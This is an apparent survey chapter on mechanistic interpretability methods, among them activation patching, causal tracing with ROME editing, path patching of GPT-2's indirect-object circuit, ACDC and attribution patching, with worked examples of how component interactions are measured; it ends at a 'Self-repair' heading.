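# Causal, subnetwork and weight-based methods for finding interacting components in neural networks

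## Components, features and interactions in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well on its training examples, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get its results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts work together, and test the hypothesis.

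A component is a part of the network, of any size, that serves as a unit of explanation, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of internal values, or a piece of the weights. Components rarely act alone, and what one contributes can depend on which others are active. To find interacting components, some researchers change values inside the network while it runs and observe how the output changes. Some look for a small subset of the weights that does one job by itself, or train networks so that such subsets form. Others examine the weights to work out how they combine their inputs.

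### The transformer as a graph

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum. Every token position has one vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next. At any position, then:

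final vector = token embedding + sum of attention head outputs + sum of MLP layer outputs

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each position up to and including the current one, takes a weighted average of what those positions hold, and writes a transformed copy into the current position's stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so it makes sense to talk about a single head's contribution.

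*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) represents a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. An edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first enters the input of the second. Since every layer reads the whole sum, every component has an edge to every component in later layers. Many of these edges may carry very little. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have tens of thousands, so two heads can use separate subspaces and not interact. To estimate the strength of an edge, Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one, and they call the product virtual weights.

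The numbers that flow through the graph are activations, which change with every prompt. The weights stay the same once training ends. Sharkey and colleagues emphasize that the weights, together with the nonlinear functions and the rest of the architecture, implement the mechanism, whereas activations only pass through it. An explanation based on activations therefore depends on the set of inputs used. An explanation based on weights need not, but it has to account for the nonlinear functions, which is hard to do. Elhage and colleagues made progress on small models partly by leaving out the MLP layers, on which they had had much less success.

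### Features and superposition

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates for components, but are poorly suited to the role. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues (2020), who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, and it need not align with any neuron. In the standard example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

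*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a network mixes its features across neurons to make room for more of them. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference stays small if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

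Two features stored in one dimension can interfere with each other. For example, a network can store the features x₁ and x₂ as the single number h = x₁ − x₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is present, the readout is exact. When both have the value 1, h is 0 and so are both readouts. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, this happens in one input out of ten thousand.

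Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks of this kind, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W compresses many features into a few dimensions. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the researchers made features sparser, the networks stored more features than there were dimensions, at first in opposite pairs like x₁ and x₂ above and then in other geometric arrangements. Linear networks, which lack the ReLU, never stored more features than dimensions. The data were synthetic and the networks were tiny, and the researchers say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is valid or merely useful.

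The usual tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes f = ReLU(Eh + c), and its decoder rebuilds the vector as Df + d. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature, and the matching entry of f gives its strength on the current input. The reconstruction is never exact. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 that used a dictionary of 16 million entries. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on its training data, so its features may not be the network's own basic units.

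### What an interaction is

Suppose that each of two components, a and b, can be present (1) or absent (0), and let y(a,b) be some number that measures the network's output. The interaction between them is

I = y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

I can be regrouped as [y(1,1) − y(0,1)] − [y(1,0) − y(0,0)], which is the effect of a when b is present minus the effect of a when b is absent. If I is zero, the effects of a and b add. The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Epidemiologists apply it to pairs of risk factors and call it the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

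Two small units with binary inputs show the two ways effects can fail to add. The AND unit is y = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The OR unit is y = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The sum a + b has no interaction, so all of the OR unit's interaction comes from subtracting the AND unit, which reverses the sign.

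In a real network, researchers can ablate a component, which means starting from a normal run and removing that component's contribution, but they can seldom set components to 1 and 0 at will. If they started from the input (1,1) and set the removed inputs to 0, they would see the following.

| Unit | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop | I |
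|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum, y = a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The joint drop minus the sum of the single drops is always −I. In the OR row, removing one component at a time changes nothing, which would suggest that neither input matters, although the output depends only on those two inputs. Mueller treats this as a case of overdetermination, an old problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

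In large networks, the effect of removing several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to somebody, and the model has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads normally produce the name. Removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

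Papers disagree about which sign of I to call redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) calls a positive I synergy and a negative I redundancy, which makes the OR unit the redundant one. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses "redundancy" for a joint drop smaller than the sum of the single drops, which describes the AND row. Both usages are reasonable (once a is removed from the AND unit, removing b as well is redundant), so readers need to check the formula behind either "synergy" or "redundancy".

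A connection exists wherever one component influences another, which is different from an interaction. In the plain sum, both inputs have a connection to the output, but I is zero. Two components can also interact without a connection between them. In the AND unit, a and b do not influence each other and meet only at the neuron. Components in a chain can produce the AND row as well. If a later head works entirely on what an earlier one wrote, removing either of them stops the behaviour, and removing both does no further harm. We therefore cannot infer the wiring from the value of I. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions such serial dependence as one way AND structures arise in transformers, and backup heads as the parallel, OR-like case.

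An interaction can also be a side effect of how the network stores features. In the one-dimensional example above, the readout of the first feature is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for which I = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. This interaction is as strong as the OR unit's, although the two features may be unrelated except that they share a dimension.

The interaction also depends on the choice of y. If y = e^(a+b), the interaction is (e − 1)², about 2.95, but the logarithm of y is a + b, which has none. Language models use exponentials to turn logits into probabilities, so two components whose effects on a logit add exactly will usually interact if one measures the probability instead.

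The interaction between two components can also depend on the state of the others. Aghilar and colleagues use the parity of three binary inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The interaction between the first two inputs is −2 when the third is 0 and +2 when it is 1, so it averages 0. The same is true of every pair, although the three inputs together fully determine the output.

### Ways of removing a component

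The table sets removed inputs to 0, which is called zero ablation. In a real network this is rather arbitrary, since 0 need not be a neutral value for an activation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that it also causes a practical problem. Later components read the common stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can give them values unlike any that occurred in training, and they may then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mueller makes an exception for the features of a sparse autoencoder, because their default value is 0.

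Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, computes a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples. Mean ablation keeps the part of the component's output that is the same on every input and removes only the part that varies, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes it as the conservative choice. Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the component's activation on another, randomly drawn input, so the replacement is at least a value the component takes.

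The choice of replacement value affects the interaction measured in the two units. Let a and b be independent, each equal to 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Mean ablation replaces a removed input with 0.5. Starting from (1,1), the AND unit's output falls to 0.5 if one input is removed and to 0 if both are, so the drops add exactly and I is 0. The OR unit's output stays at 1 even with both inputs removed, so I is again 0. Mean ablation hides both interactions by using a value that neither input ever has. With resampling, the AND unit's average output is 1/2 when one input is resampled and 1/4 when both are, while the OR unit's is 1 and 3/4. I is then 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR, which have the right signs but are a quarter of the right size. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret if the replacement value isn't reported.

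### The approaches and their questions

Several approaches work on activations. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another to locate the information that determines the output. Circuit discovery extends this to find the components and connections that together carry out a given behaviour. Causal abstraction starts with a researcher's proposed algorithm and tests whether the network's internal states play the same causal roles as the algorithm's variables. Other methods replace neurons and attention heads with learned features and trace which features influence others as the network produces an answer.

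Researchers who study subnetworks can learn a mask, a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiply the weights, to find how small a part of the network can still do the task alone. Others study whether changing the training can make the network sparse or divide it into separable modules, instead of searching for subnetworks afterwards.

The remaining approaches try to explain the weights themselves. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses layers without the usual nonlinear functions, because the weights alone then show how each pair of inputs interacts to produce an output. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary network into a sum of parameter components to find which of them the network needs for a given input.

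## Causal tracing and activation patching

A neuron may be active whenever a model gives the right answer without helping to produce it. Activation patching checks whether the neuron contributes by replacing its activation with the one from a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the output depends on something the activation carries.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) bases its version on causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the paper's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug has a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds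 to the aspirin.

They used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Let y(p, q) be this ratio when the prompt contains the word p and the mediator has the value it would take if the prompt contained q. Then:

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

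natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is about 93. The direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while holding the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the original prompt but patching in the mediator's value from the run with the changed prompt. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts.

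The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. What remains after subtracting both is

[y(man, man) − y(man, nurse) − y(nurse, man) + y(nurse, nurse)] / y(nurse, nurse)

The numerator is the interaction I, here between the mediator and every other route from the prompt to the output. Vig and colleagues found that the remainder was close to zero for the attention heads of GPT-2 small.

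They also compared patching many components together with patching each one separately and adding up the effects. For attention heads, the two results differed by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, whereas the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects, but the measure may explain much of this gap. Effects that add on the logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. The natural logarithm of 113.3 (the joint effect plus one) is 4.7, so many small effects that added perfectly on the logits would produce a gap of about this size. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other measures of bias, so there may also be some amplification.

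### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
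2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, those of the Space Needle). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The model loses information about the subject and will usually get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they use the noised embeddings again but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

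If P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*ₕ in the run with activation h restored, then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*ₕ − P*

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual stream vector recovered much of this loss at two sites. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. They then restored only the MLP or attention outputs, several adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.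 Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at the subject's last token while freezing the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. A clean vector from a low layer therefore has little effect unless the middle MLP layers can process it. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

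To test this, they edited the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the output matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for a key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took the key k* that the layer computes for "Space Needle", searched for a value v* that made the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

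Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from the keys of Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other memories small. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence that tracing had found the right place.

### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They can also put corrupted activations into a clean run, which is noising. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The AND and OR units show how far apart the answers can be. Let both inputs be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

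| Unit | Output when a is restored in the corrupted run | Output when a is corrupted in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |

Restoring one site at a time misses both inputs of the AND unit, and corrupting one site at a time misses both inputs of the OR unit. The drop from corrupting a is its effect when b is present, and the gain from restoring a is its effect when b is absent, so the difference is I. Patching the same site in both directions therefore measures how strongly it interacts with everything else the corruption changed, but doesn't identify which components it interacts with.

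Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, whose clean value already reflects the clean head and embeddings, so nothing else has to be restored. Similarly, the vector that Meng and colleagues restored at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Its large effect shows that the information passes through that point, but not that layer 15 retrieves it. The experiments on separate MLP and attention outputs are better evidence of where the model retrieves the fact.

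### How the corruption and the measure change the result

Noised embeddings are unlike anything a model receives in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower by the Colosseum, on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with replaced subjects. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, however, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

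They also found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. In the Mary and John sentences, certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. When they added noise, the heads gave the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct them recovered the model's full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

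Replacement, however, can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that determine that the answer must be a country. Noise removes more of the model's information about the subject, so some of the higher peak may be real. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible but do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

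The importance of the last subject token also depends partly on how the effect is measured. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Another option is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one, the effects at its last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens if measured by probability, but only 1.22 times if measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect in the last case.

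Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the name task, corruption had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They therefore missed one of two heads known to suppress the right name, but found both when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Some later studies have adopted the logit difference, including *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which uses it on models that send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks.

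### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, although ROME and a related method work well on layers 4–9. The researchers applied ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

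At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME almost always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and harder problems, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The gain was largest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt,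 the kind of input that tracing uses.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights would alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute.

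If any middle layer could hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, we would also expect edits to work in many places. This defends their account of recall, but not the use of tracing to choose a layer for a particular fact. A successful edit is also no evidence that tracing found the right layer, since the edit would probably have worked at other layers too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model that is not a transformer, cites the result as a reason for trying ROME at every layer.

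More recent work suggests that the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing procedure on four models and again found an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late one dominated by attention. Disabling MLP layers and estimating effects from gradients also identified the early site. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for such experiments, gives an example where the exact layer depends on the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but such variation makes it hard to choose a single layer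 to edit.

### Sites that work together

Most tracing studies measure one site at a time and rank the sites by their effects. This ranking can be misleading if the effects are not additive. Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent MLP layers together, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. With the original noise corruption and probability metric, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. Single layers had only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers in a window may jointly perform a step that none performs alone, or that restoring all of them stops corrupted information from re-entering between them.

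Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as the sets grow, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs but about 770 trillion sets of ten. Yan and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to search for a strong set. They give each component a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far to replace its activation with the one from the other run, and adjust all the numbers together. A penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1 and keeps the set small.

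Choosing attention heads jointly gained little in GPT-2 medium on a set of gender-bias sentences. The 40% of heads with the strongest individual effects changed the bias measure by 0.388, and a jointly chosen set of the same size changed it by 0.404. This fits the earlier finding that the effects of heads in GPT-2 are nearly additive. In Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, the figures were 0.415 and 2.747, so ranking heads individually missed most of the possible effect. With 10% of the same model's heads and another set of sentences, the joint search did worse, reaching 0.366 against 0.450 for the heads with the strongest individual effects.

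Even a successful joint search does not show how the components combine. On a task about variables in equations, Yan and colleagues' method selected eight attention heads and two MLP layers in LLaMA-13B. The list does not show whether one of these heads uses another's output or whether each affects the answer separately.

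## Tracing connections between components to find circuits

Researchers patch connections instead of whole components to find out which heads use which outputs. They change what one component receives from another and leave the receiving component's other inputs unchanged. The components and connections that matter form a circuit, a subgraph that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

### Path patching

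Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure how much a sender (an attention head) affects the output through a receiver (an input to some later component), they run the network four times:

1. They run it on the original prompt and save all activations.
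2. They run it on a second prompt that lacks the relevant information and save those activations too.
3. They run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the second prompt and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. They record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. They run the original prompt once more and replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

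The change in the final output is the effect of that connection. Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks any route from sender to receiver through a third head. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a "direct" path can still run through them.

An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position to determine where to attend, then copies information from the values at the positions it attends to. Path patching can target each input separately, so it can show whether one head affects where another attends or what the other copies.

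### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification, the task in the Mary and John sentences, where GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives the drink. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits. The second prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

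The researchers worked backwards from the output. Taking the final residual stream as the receiver, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that clearly pushed the output towards the right name. These are the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

The next step was to ask why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". With the name movers' queries as the receiver, path patching picked out four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). With the values of those heads as the receiver, it led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

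| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by attending to the token after the first "John", using keys from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
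| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Affect the output more strongly after the name movers are gone, in most cases by copying names |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested them by patching in outputs from prompts with one or both signals reversed. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 1.77 with the name signal reversed, −0.99 with the position signal reversed and −3.16 with both reversed. The interaction is 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, which is small next to the separate effects of 1.78 and 4.54, so the two effects are nearly additive even though both signals pass through the same heads.

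### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such removals.

A circuit can therefore perform well and still leave out something the model would use. If two identical circuits feed an OR unit, for example, either one alone reproduces the model's behaviour. To detect such cases, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when every head outside X is mean-ablated:

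- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well as K makes a clear difference to F.

The circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is 87% of the model's performance. Removing any one of the heads changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the model's, provided that a suitable set of other heads was removed first. The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, then compares their logit differences. The circuit passed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a greedy search found sets for which the gap reached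 3.09, so the circuit missed much of what the model does when certain heads are removed.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design inputs that cause the model to make more errors. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed intact in every test. Removing every MLP layer after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task.

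### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each new receiver by hand. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated this process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted run.
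4. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's, usually by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain, and the components they connect to the output, are the circuit.

Each edge needs its own forward pass, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value of each head count as separate inputs.

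Because removed edges stay removed, the result of each test depends on the earlier ones. Take the AND and OR units again, with both inputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. ACDC keeps both edges into the AND unit. At the OR unit, it removes the first edge it tests, since the output stays at 1, and must then keep the second. Either edge would be sufficient, so the order of testing decides which one ACDC keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of ACDC can return different circuits that do the same job.

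They also found that circuits can look more faithful than they are. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the algorithm removed. In a copying task on Pythia models, this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids the separate forward passes by estimating the effects from gradients. Let a be a component's activation in one run, a + δ its activation in the other, and M(a) the output measure. Then

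M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of a. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the network. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for all components, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each one.

Edge attribution patching (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) extends this to connections. A receiver v reads a sum that includes the output of the sender u, so patching this one edge changes v's input by δᵤ, the change in u's output. The score is

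score(u → v) = δᵤ · ∇M(input of v)

The same three passes now score all 32,491 edges.

The estimate is good only if M is close to a straight line between the two activations. For example, if y = min(2a, 1), with a = 1 in the clean run and a = 0 in the corrupted run, the slope at a = 1 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but the true output falls from 1 to 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H contains the second derivatives of M. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and very little from the curvature at the patched component.

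For the five components with the largest effects, the attribution patching estimates differed from real patching by an average of 18% of the range of true effects for indirect object identification in GPT-2, and 53% for factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. One previous token head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

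The usual fix is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the slope is 0 for half the way and 2 for the other half, so the average is 1 and the estimate is correct. In Zhang and Wang's tests, ten steps reduced the error from 18% to 3% on the GPT-2 task, but only from 52% to 41% on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Running these steps separately for each head in a model of 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Zhang and Wang instead add the term ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. Applying this correction in five steps reduced the error on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4%.

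EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is cheaper because it moves the whole input from corrupted to clean and scores all edges at each step. This also changes what the score means. The table shows what each method reports for the edges from a and b:

| Method | AND unit (I = 1) | OR unit (I = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
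| Edge attribution patching, gradient from the clean run | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one edge at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both inputs moved together | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| ACDC | keeps both | keeps one |

Path patching and edge attribution patching score connections one at a time, with the rest of the network held fixed. If both inputs change together, integrated gradients includes their joint effect but splits it equally between them, so the AND and OR units get the same scores. ACDC is sensitive to joint effects only through the order in which it removes edges, and none of these four methods measures I.

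### Self-repair

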